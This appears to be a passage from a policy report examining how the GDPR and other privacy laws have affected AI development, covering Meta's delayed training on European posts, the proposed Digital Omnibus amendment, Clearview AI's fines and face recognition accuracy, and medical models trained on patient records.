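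A developer that serves Europeans without an EU office is still subject to the GDPR, and it faces every national authority instead of one lead authority. Even when a company has a lead authority, other authorities can take urgent measures in their own territory for up to three months. A fine is hard to collect if the company has no European assets to seize, but authorities can put pressure on other businesses that have a presence in Europe. In June 2025, for example, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

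The Italian ban also did little to restrict DeepSeek's models. The company had published the weights of its main models, so an Italian firm could download one and run it on its own servers without sending any data to China. DeepSeek could also keep training new models in China, where the Garante cannot enforce its orders.

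## Meta's training on European users' posts and the proposed GDPR amendment

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has its EU headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is its lead data protection authority in the EU. In June 2024, at the DPC's request, Meta postponed training its language models on Europeans' public posts. It started in May 2025, eleven months later than planned. The EU is now negotiating an amendment to the GDPR that would name legitimate interest as a legal basis for such training.

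### The pause

In March 2024, Meta told the DPC that it wanted to train its Llama models on posts, comments and captioned photos that adults in the EU had made public. The plan excluded private messages and the accounts of people under 18. *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), a post on Meta's website, says the company sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. Meta set 26 June as the starting date.

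On 6 June noyb, a privacy organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, announced complaints in 11 EU countries. According to *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), noyb objected that Meta's new privacy policy also covered non-public data and gave people no effective right to be forgotten. Eight days later Meta announced the pause, which Fratta called "a step backwards for European innovation". The DPC (2024) welcomed the pause as Meta's own decision. Because no authority had issued an order, Meta had nothing to challenge in court, and the question of whether the plan was legal remained open.

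### The EDPB's opinion and the Hamburg view

Europe's authorities still had no common position in September 2024, when the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. The opinion explained when a model is anonymous, when a developer can rely on legitimate interest, and what follows if the training was unlawful. It did not rule on any company's plan.

The EDPB left authorities to decide case by case whether most models are anonymous, but it said models designed to reproduce personal data, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be considered anonymous.

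Hamburg's data protection authority, which supervises Meta's German office, argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and keeps only numerical relationships between them, so the weights contain no record of any individual. If this is right, nobody can demand that a developer delete personal data from a model, and a company can lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it.

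The argument about storage is weak. A compressed file doesn't contain readable names either, but anyone with the right software can recover them. The EDPB similarly said that encoded information can still relate to a person. Pesch lists studies in which researchers extracted training text from models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude. Hamburg's argument is stronger for ordinary users, since a model is unlikely to have memorised a comment that appeared once on Facebook. A case-by-case test allows for both facts but gives developers little certainty before training.

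The opinion listed safeguards that could tip the legitimate-interest balancing test in a developer's favour. One is an unconditional opt-out before training starts, which goes further than the GDPR's ordinary right to object. Others are a waiting period between collecting data and using it, and replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones. None of these should reduce capability much, because a model can learn German just as well from a post with an invented name as from one with a real name.

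Meta overstated what the opinion contained. Its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) states that the EDPB had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The EDPB had only set out general criteria, and Meta revised its plan before restarting. A footnote in the opinion also cites a 2023 case about Meta's use of data for advertising and other purposes, in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights given the scale of that use.

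Unlawful training can affect the legality of later use only if the model still contains personal data. A developer may break the law again each time it runs such a model. A company that uses another developer's model must make an appropriate check of how that developer trained it, for instance whether a court or an authority has found a violation. This duty gives companies a reason to avoid models that may have been trained unlawfully. Authorities can also order a developer to erase unlawfully used data or, in serious cases, the model itself.

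### The restart and the Cologne ruling

Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that it would go ahead with training on European users' posts, and began on 27 May. By then it had accepted several recommendations from the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). According to the DPC (2025), Meta gave users more notice, made the objection form easier to use and ensured that the form worked inside its apps throughout Europe. It also removed identifying details from the data and filtered the training set and the model's output.

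These changes improved people's chances of keeping their data out of training, but Meta kept all the main kinds of data in its plan. It also added people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant, which in June 2024 it had mentioned only as a future possibility. Pesch points out that these conversations can include other people's private messages if a recipient shares them with the assistant.

A consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction to stop the training. It argued that Meta had not shown that it needed the posts. Meta replied that less intrusive data would not work as well, because its model had to learn regional customs. On 23 May, after the brief review usual in urgent cases, the court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis and refused the injunction.

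The court also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest online platforms. The DMA bars these platforms from combining personal data from two of their services without consent. In the court's view, Meta would be combining data only if it deliberately linked a person's Facebook data to that person's Instagram data, so putting partly de-identified fragments from both services into one training set did not count. The judges acknowledged that some legal scholars disagree and that they had no time to refer the question to the Court of Justice because the case was urgent.

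Lawyers disagree about the quality of the ruling. The law firm Freshfields (2025) finds the dismissal convincing. Pesch criticises the court for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page statement that the DPC published the night before the hearing. The law firm Loschelder (2025) notes that the parties could not appeal.

At the hearing, the Hamburg commissioner abandoned his view that language models are not personal data and announced urgent action against Meta, according to two attendees who spoke to Pesch, one of them from the plaintiff's side. Taylor Wessing (2025), also a law firm, reported that he wanted to keep Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three more months. He dropped the plan after the judgment for the sake of a consistent European approach. In August, a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed another application because the matter was no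 longer urgent, so neither German court examined the training in full proceedings.

### Where the eleven months went

Meta paused twelve days before its planned start, so the time from the announcement to the first day of training was 347 days.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the pause to the DPC's request for an opinion | 14 June to 4 September 2024 | 82 |
| Preparation of the opinion | 4 September to 17 December 2024 | 104 |
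| From the opinion to the start of training | 17 December 2024 to 27 May 2025 | 161 |

Nearly half of the delay came after the EDPB had answered the legal questions. Meta spent this time revising its plan, discussing it with the authorities and, in the last six weeks, notifying users.

The United Kingdom has nearly the same data protection law as the EU. Meta paused training there in June 2024 too, but announced in September that it would go ahead. Meta had to satisfy only one regulator there, whereas in the EU the DPC consulted its counterparts in every member state. This suggests that coordination between authorities caused much of the EU delay, which supports von Grafenstein's view that the way the GDPR is applied is a bigger problem than its text.

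Brazil, whose data protection law resembles the GDPR, resolved the matter faster still. On 2 July 2024 its authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' data for AI training or pay a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000). Meta withdrew its generative AI features from the country in response. The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta promised to notify users and simplify its objection form. The ban lasted two months, compared with more than eleven for Meta's voluntary pause in the EU.

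### X and LinkedIn

X, formerly Twitter, began using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok without waiting for the DPC. In July 2024 users discovered that a default setting allowed this. The DPC applied to the Irish High Court in August, and X agreed to stop using the European data it had processed for training between 7 May and 1 August. X made the commitment permanent in September, and the DPC ended the court case. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on Europeans' posts.

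The loss of this data had no visible effect on Grok. Its developer, xAI, released Grok 3 in February 2025, and it was among the most capable models of the time. The lost posts were a small part of the data xAI could use, which still included posts from the rest of the world and text from the public web.

LinkedIn offers clearer evidence that talks with a regulator can reduce the data a company uses. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, began training AI on its members' data in 2024 but left Europe out. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it planned to include Europeans from November. The DPC (2025) reported that, after the talks, LinkedIn used fewer kinds of personal data, drew them from a shorter period and filtered out potentially sensitive material such as posts about trade unions. The DPC stressed that it had not approved the training or found it compliant. Any effect on frontier models would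 be hard to detect, because LinkedIn was training models for its own service.

### AI products that reached the EU late

Meta's AI assistant is one of several AI products that Europeans received months after people elsewhere. Companies have blamed different laws for these delays, and in some cases they have not blamed any law.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
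| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR: the DPC wanted more information |
| Anthropic's chatbot Claude | July 2023 | May 2024 | No law named |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR, according to Meta |
| Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies and residents | Unpredictable regulation, according to Meta |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | DMA, according to Apple |
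| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | No law named |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | DMA, according to Apple |

Apple's delays were about competition law. The DMA requires Apple to let rival products work with the iPhone on equal terms, and Apple said it could not do this safely in time. The Mac release supports that explanation. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs in October 2024, at the same time as Americans. The GDPR applies to both Macs and iPhones, but the EU has not put the Mac's operating system under the DMA.

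The GDPR explains part of Meta AI's eighteen-month delay in Europe, but probably not all of it. The assistant launched in the United States in September 2023, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews, so Europeans had already been without it for nearly nine months when Meta paused its training. Meta launched it in Europe in March 2025, two months before training on any of the disputed posts, so the missing data evidently did not prevent a release. Fratta had written in June 2024 that Meta could not launch there without local information, because it could offer only "a second-rate experience". Legal uncertainty is a more convincing reason for the delay, since the launch came three months after the EDPB's opinion.

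Meta also withheld the Llama 3.2 vision models from European companies, which was more serious than delaying a chatbot because start-ups build products on such models. European companies could still use the text-only versions, and Europeans could use products that others had built with the vision models. None of these delays made a model less capable, although five months without a product can matter in a fast-moving field.

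### Whether Meta's models got worse

The pause in training on European users' posts cannot have affected Meta's best models of 2024, because Meta had already collected their pretraining data. When Meta released the first Llama 3 models that April, it said their training data included no user data from its services. Llama 3.1, released in July, used text up to December 2023 and matched the leading closed models on many tests.

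Llama 4, released in April 2025, is a better test. Meta says its training data included public posts from Facebook and Instagram, but the company had not yet begun training on posts from the EU. The model disappointed many developers, but the lack of European posts is unlikely to be the reason, because Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had stronger models at the time without Meta's access to Facebook and Instagram posts.

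A rough calculation also suggests a small effect. Suppose the EU posts would have added one trillion tokens, or about 750 billion words. With roughly 260 million Facebook users in the EU, that is nearly 2,900 words of public posts and comments per user, which is probably an overestimate. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, on about 40 trillion tokens, so the posts would have increased the total by 2.5%. In a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, the part of a model's average penalty for poor predictions that comes from limited data is proportional to D^−0.28, where D is the number of tokens. Increasing D by 2.5% reduces this part by about 0.7% (1.025^−0.28 ≈ 0.993), which would be too small to detect on most tests.

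The calculation treats every token as equally useful, which may not be true of slang or dialect. Meta argued that it needed the posts for both, as well as for local knowledge, humour and sarcasm. A model trained on little informal Slovene or Maltese could well be worse at understanding it, even if its average score hardly changes. But Meta reported that Llama 4 was trained on ten times as many non-English tokens as Llama 3, which shows that it could find plenty of such text without Europeans' posts. Pesch doubts the value of most social media text, which she calls a "digital garbage dump", but thinks that images with captions may be useful.

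Meta has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the European posts, so the case is evidence only that Meta had less data for about a year and released a product late in one region. Any loss of capability was probably small and limited to European languages and culture.

### The amendment on AI training

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, a new Article 88c of the GDPR would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI under certain conditions. Developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests and give everyone an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The Commission also proposed an exception for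 sensitive data that enters AI training by accident, and a narrower definition of personal data.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the AI rule, Article 88c, on condition that it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). Sealmetrics, a web analytics company, lists their main concerns as large-scale scraping, the need for a right to object that works in practice, and the need for stronger protection of children's data. Both bodies firmly opposed the new definition of personal data, which in the Supervisor's view "would significantly narrow the concept" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

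The Council, in which national governments negotiate EU laws, at first went further than the regulators and removed the AI rule. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, a report on the Council's draft of 15 April, treated the matter as settled. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that only Recital 33a remained by May. A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding. The draft also dropped the unconditional right to object, a safeguard for the public that was meant to accompany the clearer rule for developers.

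A vote planned for late June did not take place because Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (AAVIT, 2026), a notice from a Czech technology association. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and brought the AI rule back. By 21 September the Austrian Greens had obtained a leaked draft, which they called a blank cheque for AI corporations (Grüne, 2026).

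Several governments also objected, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real data and then anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Germany, by contrast, asked the Council to exempt certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

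The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026, which renumbered the AI rule as Article 88bis. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI rule. Both accounts may be correct, because the vote was on the whole package and Germany had other complaints, including the rules on cookie banners.

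| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Article 88c | Recital 33a only | Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Unconditional | Ordinary GDPR right | Ordinary GDPR right |
| Sensitive data in AI training | New exception | Narrower exception | Exception with safeguards |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged | Unchanged |

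Parliament has to agree on a position before it can negotiate with the Council, and aims to do so in February 2027. The two members leading the work disagree. Aura Salla, a conservative, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data, while Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection. They also have more than 1,500 amendments from other members to consider, so the wording could still change considerably.

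### The arguments for and against

Supporters mainly want legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, welcomes Article 88c because it would remove uncertainty that has hindered European AI development. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the law firm Noerr, argues that nobody will invest heavily in European AI infrastructure without a reliable legal basis for training. Barczentewicz wants legislators to settle the questions that the EDPB left to individual authorities. Meta's experience gives them some support, since even a large company with many lawyers waited half a year for regulators to agree on the criteria.

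Schrems makes the most forceful case against the rule, calling it a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement on the Council's vote. His organisation reads Article 88bis as a presumption that AI companies' interests outweigh people's rights. This would let companies use old chats and posts, and data about people who were never their customers, without asking anyone. noyb argues that the Council's safeguards merely repeat existing duties, and that the main winners would be American corporations with decades of stored data, because most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete.

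The amendment's effect depends on which part of the legitimate-interest test it settles. If it only confirms that developing AI is a legitimate interest, it settles the step that developers already pass most easily. If it also presumes, as noyb believes, that this interest outweighs people's rights, regulators would lose much of their power to demand safeguards. Pressure of this kind led to the changes at Meta and LinkedIn. Rudl's account is less alarming than noyb's, since Article 6 would remain the legal basis and people would keep a right to object.

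The claim that companies could use the data with "virtually no restrictions" seems exaggerated, even on noyb's reading. Data minimisation, purpose limitation and the duty to inform people would still apply unless the final text says otherwise.

### What would change for developers

Meta relied on legitimate interest in 2024, two years before the Council's vote, and the Cologne court accepted that legal basis. LinkedIn also based its plan on legitimate interest. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, for such companies the proposed Article 88c "clarifies, but it does not transform".

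If the amendment had applied in June 2024, it might have spared Meta some of the 186 days between the pause and the EDPB's opinion, though probably not all of them, because the DPC also had concerns about notices and the objection form and asked the EDPB about anonymity and unlawful training as well. Shortening the pause by a few months would have brought Meta's assistant to Europe sooner, but would hardly have changed what its models could do.

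The Council's version of the amendment would require a weaker right to object than Meta already offers. Meta has promised to honour every objection, whereas the GDPR's ordinary right is conditional. Meta could keep its objection form, but competitors would not have to offer the same one.

The exception for sensitive data could matter more than Article 88bis, because legitimate interest alone does not cover the sensitive data in any large collection of public posts. According to Barczentewicz, a developer relying on the exception in the May draft would have to try to avoid collecting such data and erase any it found. If erasing the data was impossible or took disproportionate effort, for instance because a model had memorised it, the developer would have to prevent the data from being disclosed.

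An explicit exception would reduce the legal risk for everyone who trains on web text, because a court could otherwise reject regulators' narrow reading of the prohibition on sensitive data. It would probably help European start-ups most, because investors may refuse to fund a model that a court could declare unlawful. The largest developers have been training on such text for years without the exception, so it would give them little new data.

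## Face recognition and Clearview AI

Authorities and courts have applied privacy law more severely to face recognition than to any other kind of machine learning. Yet the technology's error rates have fallen steeply since 2018. Clearview AI, an American company that several countries have fined, says its database is now more than twenty times as large as it was in early 2020.

### How a face search works

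The software finds the face in a photo, then rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network converts the face into a list of numbers, called a template. To compare two templates a and b, the system typically calculates their cosine similarity, s = (a·b)/(|a||b|), which is close to 1 when the lists have nearly the same proportions. It reports a match if s is above a chosen threshold. Developers train the network on photos of many people, with many photos of each, adjusting its weights so that templates of the same person become more alike and templates of different people less alike.

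Face recognition uses photos in two ways. Training photos affect how well the network tells people apart, while the photos in the database determine whom a search can find. Clearview copies photos from public websites into a database and sells searches of it. If it deleted every photo of a Greek resident from that database, its customers would find fewer people in Greece, but the network would be as accurate as before.

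### The European fines

*The New York Times* revealed Clearview's practices in January 2020. Italy's Garante fined the company 20 million euros in February 2022. The regulator rejected legitimate interest as a legal basis, banned further scraping of photos of people in Italy and ordered Clearview to erase those it had (EDPB's *Facial recognition*, 2022). Greece imposed the same fine and similar orders (EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*, 2022). France gave Clearview two months to prove that it had obeyed a deletion order, and added a penalty when it sent nothing (EDPB's *Facial recognition*, 2023). The Dutch authority imposed the largest fine, along with four orders to end continuing violations (EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*).

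| Country | Decision | Fine | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | Before the Court of Appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France | October 2022 and April 2023 | €25.2 million | Unpaid |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Order to delete one complainant's data |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid, and too late to appeal |

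The EU fines total €95.7 million. The Dutch authority can impose up to €5.1 million more if Clearview disobeys its orders, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

Clearview had paid nothing toward its GDPR fines by April 2025, according to the Greek newsroom Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation with its Italian partner IrpiMedia. The company says the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It has no European assets to seize, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect such fines. Greece could not deliver its decision because nobody came to collect it from the consulate in New York. Italy asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help notifying the company, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine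 from Clearview AI*.

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Prosecutors can pursue individuals across the EU, so executives could be arrested if they travel there. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes this as a test of whether criminal law can succeed where fines have failed. The complaint is probably a more serious threat than another fine to a company without European customers.

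### The British appeal

Clearview contested the British fine, and a tribunal quashed it in 2023, holding that the regulator had no jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal upheld three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The higher tribunal ruled that selling searches to foreign police does not exempt a company from British data protection law.

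The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 and has not yet ruled. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) explains that one question is whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, which would bring it under the law even without a British office. If the regulator wins, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which still has to decide on the fine and the deletion order.

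*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that a deletion order could end its business. The argument is plausible if the company can't tell which photos show British residents, because it might then have to delete many other people's photos too. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, made the same point about France when he told reporters that nobody can determine citizenship from a photo. But Clearview removes people in some American states who ask to opt out, so it can at least find and delete the photos of people who ask.

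### The Illinois cases

Illinois's biometric privacy law has cost companies much more than the GDPR has cost Clearview, because the defendants have American assets and the plaintiffs can claim fixed damages.

| Company | Settlement | State |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $650 million | Approved in 2021, upheld in 2022 |
| Google | $100 million | Approved in 2022 |
| TikTok | $92 million | Approved in 2022 |
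| Snap | $35 million | Approved in 2022 |
| Clearview | 23% stake, worth about $52 million | Overturned in July 2026 |

Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it offered the people in its database the value of a 23% stake in the company. A federal appeals court overturned the deal in *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026) because Illinois residents would get ten shares each and people in most other states one, although nobody had separately represented the people in those other states in the negotiations. Hamilton, writing for the court, had no objection in principle to paying people in equity. The parties now have to negotiate again, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*.

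The overturned deal would have given millions of Americans a financial interest in the growth of the database that the lawsuit challenged, without further restricting Clearview's business. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in May 2022, had more practical effect because it permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless they complied with the Illinois law. Clearview has sold only to American government agencies and their contractors since at least May 2022.

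Future Illinois cases will probably cost defendants less. A 2024 amendment limits damages to one payment per person instead of one per scan. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court applied the amendment in April 2026 to cases already under way. At the lower damages rate of $1,000, an employee who had scanned a fingerprint 500 times could previously have claimed $500,000 but can now claim only $1,000.

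### A database that kept growing

| Date | Photos Clearview said it had |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 3 billion |
| December 2021 | Over 10 billion |
| March 2022 | Over 20 billion |
| March 2023 | Over 30 billion |
| November 2023 | Over 40 billion |
| June 2024 | 50 billion |
| October 2025 | Over 60 billion |
| Late 2026 | Over 70 billion |

These figures come from Clearview itself and are not entirely consistent. The company told investors in late 2021 that it was adding 1.5 billion photos a month, according to Donestech's *Clearview AI aims to put almost every human in facial recognition database*. At that rate, it would have added only about 4.5 billion by March 2022, when it announced a total of 20 billion (Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*). Still, the figures show no sign of a mass deletion after the European orders.

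The growth of Clearview's database seems to have slowed. The company added about 1.1 billion photos a month between March 2022 and June 2024, when it reached 50 billion (Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*). Since then it has added about 0.7 billion a month, if the figure of more than 70 billion in Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, is current. It has also fallen short of the 100 billion photos it told investors it could collect with another $50 million. Legal risk may have put off some investors, since Hamilton describes the company as an "undercapitalized start-up". But Clearview may also have copied the easiest websites first, and many sites now block scrapers.

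### Deleted templates and withdrawn datasets

In November 2021, eight months after the $650 million Illinois settlement won final approval, Facebook announced that it would shut down the system that recognised people in photos and delete the face templates of more than a billion users. This was probably the largest deletion of face data that any company had announced. Facebook cited public concern and unclear rules. However, it kept the users' photos and told reporters that it would keep DeepFace, the underlying recognition software, so it could still have calculated new templates and built another such service.

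Researchers lost access to several public collections of faces at around the same time. The best known is MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft released in 2016 with about ten million photos of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the web without their consent. The artist Adam Harvey and the *Financial Times* drew attention to it in 2019, and Microsoft took it down that year. The University of Washington later withdrew MegaFace, a collection of Flickr photos. Critics and journalists seem to have had more influence on these decisions than regulators, who ordered neither withdrawal.

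*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people, including MS-Celeb-1M. It found that researchers kept using withdrawn data, partly through cleaned or altered versions that other groups had published. One such version of MS-Celeb-1M contains 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people and became a standard training set for ArcFace, a widely used method. In 2021 a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing released WebFace260M, with 260 million photos of four million people, 26 times as many photos as Microsoft had withdrawn.

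Better methods also reduced the need for data. In 2015 Google trained its FaceNet system on about 200 million photos, and it correctly judged whether two photos showed the same person for 99.63% of the pairs in a standard test. ArcFace later reached 99.83% with the 5.8 million photos from MS-Celeb-1M, a public dataset. The test was almost too easy by then, so the difference in scores means little, but 3% as many photos were clearly enough to match Google's system.

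### Error rates since 2018

The best record of progress comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests developers' algorithms on photos the developers have not seen. In its 2018 evaluation, the most accurate algorithm failed to rank the right person first in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people, down from 4% in 2014.

The system also has to avoid naming someone when the person isn't in the database, so in NIST's stricter test an algorithm must return the right person with a score above a threshold. The Japanese company NEC, which has often led the rankings, reported an error rate of 0.5% for the 2018 round, 0.22% in 2021 and 0.07% in 2025, each time in a database of 12 million people. NIST may have changed some settings between rounds, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold fall.

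NIST searched a database of 1.6 million people for matches to travellers' border photos. It set the threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people not in the database would wrongly return a match. Clearview's second algorithm then missed the right person in 0.64% of searches and ranked 59th of 428. The best algorithm, from the Kazakh company QazSmartVision.AI, missed the right person in 0.13%. With photos from automatic kiosks, which are often badly angled, Clearview's miss rate was 6.61% and the lowest was 4.43%.

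Clearview claims to run the world's largest face search engine, but its algorithm ranked 59th, missing about five times as many people in border photos as the best one. Some of the difference may be due to the algorithms' ages, since developers submitted them at different times. But if the number of photos a company holds were the main limit on accuracy, Clearview should have ranked much higher.

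These test results do not measure the accuracy of Clearview's service. A false-match rate of 0.3% in a database of 1.6 million is about one false match in every 530 million comparisons. If that rate held across 70 billion photos, each search would return about 130 photos of the wrong person. Clearview must therefore use a stricter threshold, and miss more people, or rely on investigators to reject the false matches.

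The leading developers come from countries with very different privacy laws. Microsoft and the Chinese company Yitu were among the leaders in 2018. Since then, Japan's NEC, China's SenseTime and CloudWalk, and France's Idemia have all ranked at or near the top. Idemia has had to follow the GDPR throughout, so the law has not stopped European developers from reaching the front of this field, although it might seem to have done so in language models.

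Accuracy might have risen even faster without privacy law, but the best algorithm now misses only 0.13% of people when the photos are good, so more training data could lower that miss rate by at most 0.13 percentage points. There is more room for improvement with kiosk photos and surveillance video, where suitable training data is harder to find on the web.

### What Chinese police data did for software firms

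The strongest evidence that data access matters comes from China, where police forces hire private companies to analyse surveillance video. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, studied whether the video helped these companies develop software for other customers. A company that wins a police contract also gains money and a reputation, so simply comparing winners with losers would exaggerate the effect of the data.

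They therefore compared contracts that gave access to different amounts of video, because some police forces had many cameras when they signed and others had few. Suppose companies working for forces with many cameras go from four products to ten, while companies working for forces with few go from four to seven. Both groups gained a police customer, so the three extra products are the estimated effect of the richer data.

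With this approach, Beraja and colleagues found that companies with data-rich contracts released substantially more commercial software over the following years. This is stronger evidence than an increase in police software would be, because the police did not order the commercial products. The companies also produced more software for storing and handling data, which they would need if they had received more data. But police forces with many cameras may also differ in other ways, such as having more ambitious projects that teach a company more.

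The result suggests that a law keeping such video from private companies would reduce the number of products they release. It does not show how much their error rates would rise, since a company can build ten products on the same network. The video is also unusual because it can show the same person from many angles and in poor light, and police can link it to identity records. Another billion portraits from the web would probably add much less. Developers in Japan, France and Kazakhstan have matched or beaten Chinese ones on NIST's photos, presumably without access to Chinese police video.

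Since June 2025, China has required companies to have a specific purpose and a real need before they use face recognition on people, but its rules exempt research and the training of algorithms within China.

### The uses that stopped

Privacy law has restricted who may use face recognition much more than it has limited how well it works. Before the ACLU settlement, Clearview's customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage, and noyb names Walmart and Bank of America as users. American businesses have since lost that access. Google does not offer familiar-face alerts on its home cameras in Illinois, although the same cameras can recognise visitors in most other states.

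European authorities could not collect their fines from Clearview, but they could act against its customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations of heavy penalties if they use it. Clearview now says it has no customers in the EU. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned building face databases by untargeted scraping, so a European competitor using the same method is very unlikely.

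The American government has instead expanded its use of Clearview. The company signed an agreement with US Customs and Border Protection in February 2026, in addition to its $9.2 million contract with the immigration enforcement agency, according to ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI*. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the company has also built a prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates.

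Meta began using face recognition again in October 2024 to detect fraudulent advertisements that show celebrities' faces. In March 2025 it extended the tests to the EU and the UK, where public figures have to opt in. The system deletes the face data after each comparison, and Meta has not brought back automatic tagging of users' friends.

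## Medical AI trained on patient records

Developers can copy faces from the web, but they have to get most medical records from hospitals and doctors, and Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data special protection. If data protection law slows the growth of capability anywhere, one would expect it to do so here. By 2025, researchers in England and the United States had each trained a model on the records of more than 50 million people. The English project stopped within a month of its public launch and has released no results. The American model is due to reach hospitals in March 2027.

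General-purpose language models depend less on patient records, because they learned much of medicine from textbooks, journals and websites. In 2023 GPT-4 comfortably passed practice versions of the American medical licensing exam without special medical training. Public text contains much less about what happened to millions of individual patients over many years, and a model needs that information to predict what will happen to a new patient.

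### The American model

Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, pools records from its customers in a database called Cosmos. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes how Epic, Microsoft and Yale used Cosmos to train a family of models called Comet. They limited the data to adults with regular visits between 2012 and 2025, which left 118 million patients and 115 billion medical events.

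Comet treats a medical history like a text, as a sequence of tokens, and learns to predict the next one. Each diagnosis, prescription, test result or visit becomes one or more tokens, and other tokens mark the passage of time. To estimate a risk, the model simulates many continuations of a patient's history. If 9 of 60 continuations include a return to hospital within 30 days, the estimated risk is 15%.

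Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks against models they had trained separately for each task, on up to five million patient histories. The largest version, Comet-L, matched or beat these specialised models on most tasks. Its AUC for predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who returned than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Comet-L did worse than the specialised models on every diagnosis the researchers tested in patients treated for high cholesterol, and they do not know why.

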